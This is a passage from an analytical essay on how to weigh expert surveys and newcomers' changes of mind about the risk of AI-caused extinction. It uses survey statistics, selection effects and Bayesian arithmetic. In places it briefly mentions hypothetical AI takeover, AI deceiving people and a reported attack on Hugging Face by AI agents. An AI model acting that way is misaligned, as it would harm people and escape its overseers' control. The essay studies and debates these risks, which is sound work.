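Policy specialists have mostly answered different questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe equalled or exceeded what they would tolerate in the pursuit of global AI leadership. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the number surveyed as 111. The experts' answers can't be turned into a probability, because an official who sees a 0.1% risk and would tolerate 0.1% gives the same answer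 as one who sees a 20% risk and would tolerate 20%.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected probabilities from 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. The average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, was 21.5%.

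These figures are much higher than the 0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for a catastrophe by 2030, but the two studies define "catastrophe" very differently. For Saeri and colleagues, it could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. The Institute's threshold is over 800 million deaths. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an AI-caused disaster on that scale would count in the Delphi study even if hardly anyone died.

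The 18 probabilities also can't be added up, because the categories overlap. Using AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, could count as both an attack and a dangerous capability. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, and warn that small changes to the definitions could push some risks above or below 10%. Many of the panellists are also co-authors of the paper, so they had some stake in the project's success, though their individual answers stayed anonymous.

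The evidence on company leaders' views consists mainly of individual statements, such as those of Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang. Company leaders seem to expect faster progress than other experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the vast majority of its forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies suggested when they spoke of imminent superintelligence.

Employees have spoken more freely. Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about AI risk, filmed interviews with 22 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 by early October 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges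 that its sample isn't representative, because it approached its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to agree, and many of the interviewees worked on safety teams.

A survey by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 is also weak evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of the 103 researchers surveyed found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. "Major risk" is very vague, and the article doesn't explain how Cybernews found the researchers or how many others declined. Even with a random sample, a result near 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The researchers also answered only weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction in the news.

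| Survey | Who answered | Date | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 AI authors | 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5% |
| AI Impacts | 1,580 AI authors | December 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment | median 10% |
| Field | 111 AI researchers and engineers | published 2025 | whether catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% agree |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | late 2025 | catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years | mean 21.5% |
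| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 national security experts | published September 2026 | whether the risk reaches the limit they would tolerate | most say yes |
| Cybernews | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | major risk from self-improving AI within five years | 30.4% "very plausible" |

### People choose their field

People who think AI may kill everyone are much more likely to work on safety than people who find the idea silly. Safety researchers would therefore report a lot of worry in surveys even if the arguments for it were poor. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that the community of people concerned about AI filters arguments as well as people. Its members spend years improving the case for concern, while those who find it unconvincing leave and rarely write down their objections. As a result, the case for concern ends up much better developed than the case against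 it.

Suppose 1,000 students read the case for AI catastrophe, and safety organisations then hire 20 of those it persuades. A weak case might persuade only those 20, while a strong one might persuade 500. Either way, a survey of the 20 new employees would find all of them worried, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Knowing how many of the 1,000 were persuaded would be far more useful.

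The usual reply is that people also enter a field because its evidence convinced them. Nearly all doctors who study smoking believe that it causes cancer, and some chose the subject for that reason, but nobody thinks this makes them wrong. Safety researchers' reasons may likewise be sound, and other people can examine them, even though selection makes the researchers' agreement uninformative. But doctors can point to studies that compare the health of smokers and non-smokers. Safety researchers have no such studies of extinction, so outsiders depend more on their judgement.

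Selection also affects surveys of people who are already concerned about AI risk. In a survey of 44 people in AI safety, staff at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than other respondents, according to a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The institute's gloomy view presumably attracts researchers who share it.

Audiences select themselves too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median audience member put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had given 5% in answer to a similar question. Self-selection probably explains much of this difference, but the Harvard question was also about "unimpeded" AI progress and came more than two years later.

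The people who build AI are self-selected in the opposite direction from safety researchers. Someone who expects a technology to go badly is less likely to spend a career advancing it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists for this reason. The AI Impacts figures could therefore be too low, while figures from safety researchers could be too high. Nobody has measured how strong either selection effect is, so there is no particular reason to think the midpoint between the two sets of figures is right.

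### Money and reputation

Critics of the AI companies often suspect employees of exaggerating the danger to make their own work seem important. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, said in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that arguments about such danger are "sci-fi" and help the leading companies recruit certain kinds of people. Safety researchers' salaries also depend on the belief that AI is dangerous.

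Other interests push estimates down. A company that tells the public its product may kill everyone invites regulation and lawsuits, and could frighten away customers. Employees who want to stay also have a reason to believe their work is harmless. Coxon claimed in his resignation thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private.

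It is hard to tell which of these pressures is stronger, and it probably varies from person to person. Nanda called his own 10% estimate absurdly high, and said he would leave DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. That position is reasonable, but it is also comfortable for a well-paid employee. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

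Coxon gave up his job, so his salary probably doesn't explain his warning, but he did get a great deal of attention. Knowing someone's interests can help us judge how much to trust an estimate they give without an argument, but not whether an argument they make is correct.

Anonymous surveys remove some of these pressures, because employers can't punish staff for answers they can't trace. If company staff gave much higher estimates in private than in public, that would support Coxon's claim. The AI Impacts surveys aren't well suited to this test because, as Portfolio notes, they probably include too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

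### The people who don't answer

A survey with a response rate of about 10% can in principle be badly wrong. In the 2024 survey, 51% of those who answered the extinction question put the risk at 10% or more, but they were only about 5% of everyone AI Impacts had invited. Depending on what the researchers who didn't respond thought, the share of all invited researchers who put the risk that high could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%.

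Neither extreme is plausible, and Grace gives several reasons to think the true distortion is small. The invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, so most people don't know the survey will ask about extinction. AI Impacts offers respondents about $50, which attracts people with no special interest in the subject. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so very few can have quit when extinction came up.

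Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Worry about AI is unlikely to have been their reason for taking part, yet their median in 2023 was also 5%. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. So a few eager safety researchers can't be responsible for the result.

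This doesn't rule out the opposite problem, that people who despise the question refuse to answer. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that this might explain about 10% of refusals, although she thinks that figure is too high. Even if it were right, it would hardly affect the median. Of every 100 people invited in 2023, about 15 took part and 85 did not, so 8.5 would have refused for this reason. If they all put the risk at zero and the other 91.5 think like the respondents, the median for all 100 would be the respondents' 45th percentile rather than their 50th, and by Grace's figures the 45th percentile was still 5%.

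In the 2024 survey, the median estimate of the risk was 10%, and a quarter of the respondents put it at 1% or less. For the median across the whole profession to be 1%, about a third of all researchers would have to think the risk is 1% or less and never answer. That third plus a quarter of the remaining two-thirds makes half. This is possible, but it would take a large and very consistent boycott.

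AI Impacts also checked whether some groups replied more often than others. In 2023 women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who went to university in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. So correcting for who replied wouldn't necessarily lower the survey's risk estimate.

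Experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament more often than superforecasters did, so the final expert median of 3% for extinction caused by AI came from those who were willing to spend months on the tournament. That median overstates the original group's estimate if worried experts had more patience for the task, and understates it if they left because they thought the discussion was a waste of time. Comparing the first forecasts of experts who left and experts who stayed would help to show which happened.

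### How the wording changes the answer

People's answers to these questions depend heavily on details that ought not to matter. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one randomly chosen group how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked another how likely the same outcomes were to result from humans' inability to control AI. The second question covers only some of the scenarios in the first, so its estimate should have been lower, but its median was 10% and the first question's was 5%. Mentioning loss of control probably helped people imagine how a disaster might happen.

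The 2024 survey found something similar with dates. Researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Some of this 56-year gap may come from real differences between the two definitions, but the survey paper couldn't fully explain it.

The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect when it surveyed the public. It told one group the odds of other unlikely events, such as a person's 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. That group's estimates were nearly a million times lower, according to AI Impacts. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

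The Institute changed two things at once. The new format makes it easier to state a tiny probability, because people who think in percentages tend to choose whole numbers. But the lightning example may also have acted as an **anchor**, a number that pulls later estimates towards it, so the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean a tiny probability, since anyone with a one-in-a-million risk in mind could have rounded it to 0% or 1%. She also points out that people who have thought longer about AI don't give lower estimates, as they should if people only needed some reflection to arrive at tiny probabilities. Both points are persuasive about researchers, but they don't make the public's percentages more trustworthy.

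The 2022 tournament also drew a complaint that its reading material might have anchored participants' forecasts. Anchoring could have shifted everyone's forecasts, but it is a poor explanation for the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters, because reading the same numbers should have brought the two groups closer together.

Some researchers object to asking for a probability of extinction at all, because they think the question promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. Another survey asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

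The 3% doesn't contradict the 10% median, because a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is happening now. The AI Impacts respondents showed this pattern too. In 2024, 83% of them thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said this about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Still, we might expect someone who truly believed the risk of extinction was around 10% to worry about it more than about false information. Many of the 10% answers are probably rough guesses by people who had given the question little thought before the survey.

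### Checking a survey

Readers can check some of this before relying on a survey, starting with the response rate. Without it, nobody can work out how much the people who didn't respond could change the result. A low rate doesn't by itself make a survey useless. An analysis of 199 surveys that Grace cites found a median response rate of 26%, and implied that a survey sent to over 20,000 people should expect about 10%. The open-question survey of over 4,000 researchers had a response rate of 4%, so its larger sample doesn't make it more reliable than the AI Impacts surveys.

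It also helps if organisers fix their **sampling frame**, the list of people they will invite, before they begin. AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who published in six named venues in a given year, so its staff can't favour people whose opinions they already know. Palisade chose people through its own contacts, so it can't rule out this bias. But a fixed list can still cover the wrong people, as the shortage of staff from the leading AI companies shows.

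Finally, the organisers can compare early replies with late ones. People who answer only after several reminders almost didn't reply, so their opinions give some idea of what non-respondents think. In 2022, 8–9% of the people AI Impacts wrote to had replied before it sent reminders, and typically about 17% had replied after several, so the early and late groups would be similar in size. If the early group's median were 10% and the late group's were 5%, the median for the whole profession would probably be below 10%. Grace also suggests offering some randomly chosen people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents give different answers.

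## What a newcomer's change of mind is evidence of

Most people who join the field of AI safety were already worried about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that the worry is justified. An outsider who becomes worried after examining the case seems to provide better evidence. **Newly formed concern** is a person's recently acquired belief that AI could well cause a catastrophe. Its value as evidence depends on what the person already knew and on how many others read the same arguments without becoming worried.

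### Pioneers, outsiders and everyone else

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had helped invent the methods behind today's AI, but they were new to worrying about it when they became publicly alarmed in 2023. Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and when he left Google that May he said he no longer believed it. Bengio changed his mind after seeing what ChatGPT could do.

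Both men were correcting a forecast about a subject they had practiced for decades, so their change of mind is good evidence that AI was advancing faster than its inventors had expected. It is weaker evidence that advanced AI would kill people, because nobody has practice at predicting that. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) with them, saw the same progress and was not alarmed.

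Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in July 2026. At a press conference afterwards, he announced that he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân*, a Vietnamese profile, says that for a long time he didn't really believe AI would become so powerful. He changed his mind when he tried ChatGPT in 2022. He reasoned that if it could talk about chocolate and write poems, there was no obvious reason why it couldn't write equations.

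Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports, in Hungarian, further reasons that Tsimerman gave New Scientist. He had waited for years to see whether the technology would become as serious as some researchers claimed, and then watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. He also mentioned recent security incidents. One of the solved problems was a question about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Znews notes that Tsimerman had tried to solve it and failed.

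Tsimerman had changed his mind at least a year before the events of summer 2026, so his announcement that year should not be treated as a reaction to them. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, published a paper that classified the ways AI might kill everyone. In some of their scenarios AI systems turn on people deliberately, and in others they are indifferent to people and crowd out food production.

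Bill Gates is even harder to count as a 2026 convert. He said in 2015 that superintelligence concerned him, and The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) lists him among the signatories of a 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Most people who have formed an opinion since September 2026 know neither AI nor any related science. The Cyprus Mail column *Not AI doom* (2026) is typical. It supports a slowdown on the grounds that AI could do great harm, but calls the risk of extinction "probably vanishingly small". The columnist bases this on what the scientist James Lovelock once told him about climate disasters, that humans are tough and a few breeding pairs would probably survive. The standard answer is that a hostile AI, unlike a changing climate, could look for the survivors. Opinions like his mainly show which parts of the news coverage people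 found convincing.

### Gowers's essay

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, was still changing his mind when he wrote *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He wrote that until recently he had worried about climate change instead. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate.

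Part of him had avoided the subject on purpose. He wondered how he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and he didn't make a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

Then Tsimerman asked him to advise a new organisation, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Gowers agreed, and explained that he did so because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He also accepted Tsimerman's argument about the stakes. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. (That is a reason to study the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.)

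He began to read after he had joined. At a conference dinner, Jessica Wang, another mathematician who has moved towards AI safety, gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He finished it within 24 hours and thought it was better than he had expected from the reviews. He also learned some of the more disturbing details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he had missed earlier.

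Gowers thinks of arguments on a big question as coming in layers. The bottom layer holds the objections people raise when they first think about the subject. Above it are the well-known answers to those objections, then the replies to those answers, and so on. He gets annoyed when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer objection whose answer anyone could find with two seconds of searching. He realised that his own reasons for dismissing extinction from AI had been the same kind of objection.

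Gowers had even tried these objections on Yudkowsky, in a three-hour conversation they recorded in January 2025. The recording never appeared. Gowers suspects that this was because he had offered little beyond bottom-layer objections, which didn't interest Yudkowsky. Gowers's main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, outlines the usual answer to the objection that AI systems don't want anything. Systems that pursue goals are commercially valuable, so companies have a reason to build them, and training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it. This argument doesn't depend on whether a system wants things in the way a person does.

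Gowers moved from dismissing the risk to taking it seriously, but he did not become confident of disaster. He wrote that he was far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, so it would be a mistake to count him as supporting an estimate of 10%, or any other number. His essay is good evidence that the common objections have answers that an exceptionally able person can't easily dismiss.

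### Three mathematicians in Gothenburg

Other mathematicians do give numbers, some of them very high. In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a survey that asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, 60–80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little is known for anyone to give an estimate.

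The three professors' figures are at least six times the 10% median that AI Impacts found among AI researchers for a similar outcome with no date attached. But they are weak evidence that mathematicians in general give high estimates. Three people at one university are likely to have talked to one another, and they may not be newcomers. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers, has been warning the Swedish public about superintelligent AI for years, so his colleagues have had plenty of time to hear the case. Their figures are also the extreme of a sample of 50, and news summaries pick out extreme answers.

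Fredrik Heintz, a professor of computer science at Linköping University, told Swedish television in September that the risk was low but could not be ruled out, according to Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*. He expects progress in AI to slow, which would by itself explain some of the difference between his view and the mathematicians'.

### Why newcomers might deserve weight

Newcomers usually have little invested in the conclusion, because their salaries and reputations come from other work and no safety organisation chose them for their opinions. Some mathematicians have tried to protect this independence. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president to say that the speed of AI development was very worrying. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green,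 2026) presents the letter as an answer to people who suspect the AI companies of hype. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry.

Green also claimed that mathematicians "can see independently" how fast AI is advancing, perhaps better than other scientists can. This is plausible, because most people can't tell whether a problem that an AI has solved was hard, but a mathematician who spent months failing to solve it can. Still, knowing how capable AI is gives mathematicians no special insight into whether a very capable system would kill people.

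A newcomer's change of mind is also stronger evidence if the conclusion is unwelcome, because wishful thinking is then an unlikely explanation. Gowers had personal reasons to hope that the risk was negligible, and Tsimerman gave up a research career at its height.

Some newcomers could supply knowledge that the field lacks. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports a complaint by Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the areas in which they imagine it starting. If the feared disaster is an engineered virus, a virologist who examines the case for the first time may notice something that a programmer or mathematician would miss. By this standard, the most useful converts and sceptics would come from biology, power engineering and the armed forces.

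A newcomer can quickly lose their independence, however. Tsimerman never took up his post at OpenAI. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman and Critch founded MAISI in September instead. Its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. MAISI is hiring dozens of theorists and looking for more donors. Tsimerman formed his view before any of this, so it doesn't weaken his reasons. But his future statements will come from the head of an institute that needs people to think AI safety is important, and readers should treat them like those of any other safety researcher.

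### What newcomers have not read yet

People who look into AI catastrophe for the first time tend to read the same few works. Gowers relied mainly on one book and a paper by the colleague who had invited him. If that book contains a mistake that is hard for mathematicians to spot, ten mathematicians who read it may all become worried because of the same mistake.

Newcomers also tend to hear the arguments for the worry without the objections to them. Gowers learned that there are answers to his point about wants, but there are also replies to those answers. Grace, who set out the answers, objects that commercial pressure and training might produce systems that pursue goals too weakly to be driven to take over the world. A reader who stops after the first answer could easily think the matter settled.

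Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is an eminent outsider who has known the arguments for years and remains unpersuaded. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to superintelligence. In his view, every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. If the trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people, and he says his argument requires only that. This is a fair answer to the claim about a single quantity, but it leaves open how much the need for experiments would slow such a system down, which affects how much warning people would get.

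Longer study doesn't lead everyone to the same answer. *Wizards and prophets of AI* lists well-informed people who had thought about the question. Yudkowsky was certain of doom, Alexander gave it 33%, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson implied less than 2%, and the economist Tyler Cowen said that nobody can know. Grace recalls in *Will AI end everything?* that she first heard the case in 2008, from a woman who urged her to work on AI risk. She was not convinced, yet she later made the subject her career. In Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, Samuel Marks of Anthropic says that the people closest to the technology become more concerned as they gain seniority, though those who become less concerned may leave or keep quiet. A newcomer's first opinion may therefore be very different from the one she holds five years later.

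### Confidence after brief study

Newcomers may also be too sure of themselves. In four of the six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018), participants learned tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were informative but not fully reliable. They were not overconfident at first, but after a few attempts their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, because they had built elaborate, mistaken theories on very little experience. Later attempts exposed the mistakes. Confidence then levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, before beginning to rise again.

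The other two studies found a similar pattern with financial knowledge. People's opinion of their own rises sharply in young adulthood, then levels off until late in life, while their actual knowledge grows slowly throughout adulthood. *The psychology of being a beginner*, a review of this research, adds that being a beginner can lead people to make riskier decisions.

The participants in the zombie experiments corrected their mistakes as they diagnosed more patients. Someone who has just read a book on AI catastrophe has no further cases to learn from, so only other people's objections can correct her. It therefore matters a great deal whether she looks for them.

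These experiments don't show that newcomers worry too much. Someone who dismisses the whole subject after one podcast may be as overconfident as someone who says 70% after one book. Overconfidence makes both estimates too extreme, so it is a reason to distrust a newcomer's exact number more than the direction in which their estimate moved. Gowers says he is uncertain, which suggests that he, at least, has avoided the problem.

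### Counting conversions

A reader can calculate how much a newcomer's change of mind should shift her estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose the risk is either 20% or 1%, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 20%. Her overall estimate is then 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2%.

Suppose a thoughtful newcomer who studies the arguments becomes worried with probability 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. The 0.4 is large because an alarming argument can persuade intelligent people even when it is wrong. One conversion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying the reader's odds by this ratio raises the probability that the risk is high from 5% to about 7%.

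If ten newcomers become worried and she treats them as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total. Her estimate rises from 5% to about 75%.

| What the reader learns | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the risk is high | Her estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5% | 2.0% |
| One newcomer became worried | 1.5 | 7% | 2.4% |
| Ten did, each independently | 58 | 75% | 15% |
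| Ten did, all swayed by the same book in the same way | 1.5 | 7% | 2.4% |
| Ten did independently, and ten others did not | 1 | 5% | 2.0% |

The last row is the most worrying. A newcomer who studies the arguments and is not persuaded has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6, which exactly cancels one conversion. Ten such people would return the reader to 5%, but she will probably never hear of them. Newspapers report that a Fields medallist has changed career because of AI, but not that a professor read a book about AI and was not persuaded.

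One would expect about ten converts from 17 readers if the risk is high, and from 25 readers if it is low. A list of ten converts is therefore weak evidence about the risk unless we also know how many people read the arguments.

Sometimes we know how everyone in a group responded. All three winners of the 2018 Turing Award have made their opinions public. Two changed their minds and one didn't, which gives a combined ratio of 1.5 using the numbers above. The eleven sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration are another complete group, and their median estimate hardly changed. But the organisers had picked them for their scepticism, so they were probably harder to persuade than a typical newcomer.

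A change of mind is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who is hard to persuade. Suppose someone has a 0.2 probability of becoming worried if the risk is high and 0.05 if it is low. Her becoming worried has a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise a reader's probability that the risk is high from 5% to about 17%. If she is not persuaded, the ratio is 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, so about eight people like her would have to remain unpersuaded to offset one who changed her mind. A reader who thinks Gowers is very hard to fool could reasonably use similar numbers for him. These figures are guesses, though, and nobody has measured how often clever people fall for bad arguments about AI.

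A fairer test would be to choose a hundred academics at random, pay them to read the best writing on both sides, and publish everyone's estimates from before and after. This would include the people who were not persuaded, but it would still measure how persuasive the writing is, which is not quite the same as whether it is right.

### Counting the same argument twice

So far we have assumed that the reader doesn't know the arguments. Such a reader can use a newcomer's reaction as a substitute for reading the book, but someone who has already read it is in a different position.

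Suppose she read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* last year, thought it fairly good, and doubled her odds that the risk is high from 1:19 to 2:19, or about 10%. She now learns that Gowers has read it and become more worried. If she then multiplies her odds by 1.5, she reaches about 14%. But the book's arguments caused both his reaction and hers, and she has already counted them.

His reaction should change her estimate only as far as it corrects her own reading. If she followed every step and trusts her judgement completely, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%. If she was unsure about some technical steps that he is better able to check, the right ratio is between 1 and 1.5. Gowers makes this easier to judge by saying that he claims no originality and that even his own thoughts are probably standard.

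Likewise, a reader who raised her estimate after the Hugging Face attack shouldn't raise it again just because Tsimerman cites security incidents among his reasons. She can count his opinion of how hard the Erdős problem was if it is new to her, but it would mostly affect when she expects very capable AI to arrive.

People also change each other's minds. Tsimerman drew in Gowers, Wang gave him the book, and Gowers hopes his essay will nudge others. Each of them could have rejected the arguments, so their opinions together count for more than one person's, but for much less than if each had worked out the case alone.

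### Worry that people can see coming

Gowers put off reading about AI partly because he suspected where it might lead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that a person who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now. He had noticed that whenever a much better AI model came out, many people became more afraid, including people who had expected AI to improve.

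His argument relies on the rule that a consistent person's estimate today must match the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. The same rule limited how far the sceptics could expect a METR finding to move them. She can still predict the direction of a change. If she is 99% sure who won an election, she should expect tomorrow's newspaper to raise that to 100%. The 1% chance of a drop to zero balances the likely small rise.

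GPT-6 was still hypothetical when Carlsmith used it as an example. Suppose a man thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever. If it is, he will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, he will put it at 10%. His estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If he says 10% today because GPT-6 feels remote, his estimates are inconsistent.

The rule also limits how likely people can think it is that they will become much more worried. The chance they give to their estimate ever becoming x times larger can be at most 1/x. Someone whose estimate is 1% can give at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 10%. If she gave that a 20% chance, those futures alone would contribute 2% to the average of her possible future estimates, which is supposed to be 1%.

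Suppose someone who is afraid to open a book puts the risk at 2%, but sees a one in four chance that reading it would raise his estimate to 30%. That chance alone contributes 7.5% to his expected future estimate, so his estimate should already be at least 7.5%. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever drop to 99%.

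Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, if the systems did arrive. When he imagined facing billions of machines that were better than humans at science and strategy, he realised he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would make him. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

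Someone who expects to become more worried about AI should raise her estimate of the risk now only if better information will cause the worry. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand, because her fear won't be evidence about the plane's safety. Similarly, if a book is said to convert everyone who reads it, and would do so whether or not its argument was sound, a reader can predict her conversion but has no reason to change her mind in advance.

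Sometimes a small rise in worry is predictable and reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about a boat on a river. The people on board think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream saying so. They will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but probably safe should expect a similar small rise in her estimate as it approaches. If she jumps to 50%, either she has learned something surprising or her earlier estimate was wrong.

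In the second case, he recommends just saying "oops". A person who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right shouldn't settle for 1% to look consistent. Few people have worked out how their opinions might change, and very small numbers are especially unreliable. Someone asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰, which is ten billion times higher, even though nothing has happened in between.

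A reader who already expects newspapers to report next year that a dozen more newcomers have become worried about AI, whether the risk is high or low, has no reason to become more worried when those reports appear.

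## What past shifts in risk assessment show

People have changed their minds about many dangers besides AI, and some of those changes are old enough for us to judge. It would be easy to choose examples that suit an argument. Someone who thinks the warnings about AI are foolish can list scares that came to nothing, and someone who takes them seriously can cite asbestos. A fairer method is to set conditions that don't depend on who turned out to be right:

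- An estimate of the risk, or an official position on it, already existed.
- An identifiable group of people challenged or changed it.
- Later evidence allows a judgement about who was closer to the truth.

The Space Shuttle, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering, asteroids and the human form of mad cow disease all meet these conditions, as do many other cases. Five cases are far too few to tell us how often alarms are justified. If three of five randomly chosen alarms had been right, the true share could still be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. These five also weren't chosen at random, because famous cases come to mind first. But they show what kinds of evidence changed the estimates, and whether that evidence was any good.

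| Danger | Who challenged the estimate | Earlier estimate or position | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a Space Shuttle | engineers | 1 in 100,000 per flight, according to managers | 2 losses in 135 flights |
| Meltdown of a nuclear reactor | physicists and engineers outside the study | 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year | about 1 in 4,000 worldwide |
| Epidemic caused by genetic engineering | the biologists doing the work | no estimate and no special rules | alarm in 1974, relaxed rules from 1979 |
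| Death in an asteroid impact | a physicist, a geologist and two chemists | largely ignored | 1 in 20,000 per lifetime in 1994, about 1 in a million by 2010 |
| Human form of mad cow disease | doctors | officially very unlikely | projections of 75 to 80,000 cases in 1997, then 178 British deaths |

### The Space Shuttle

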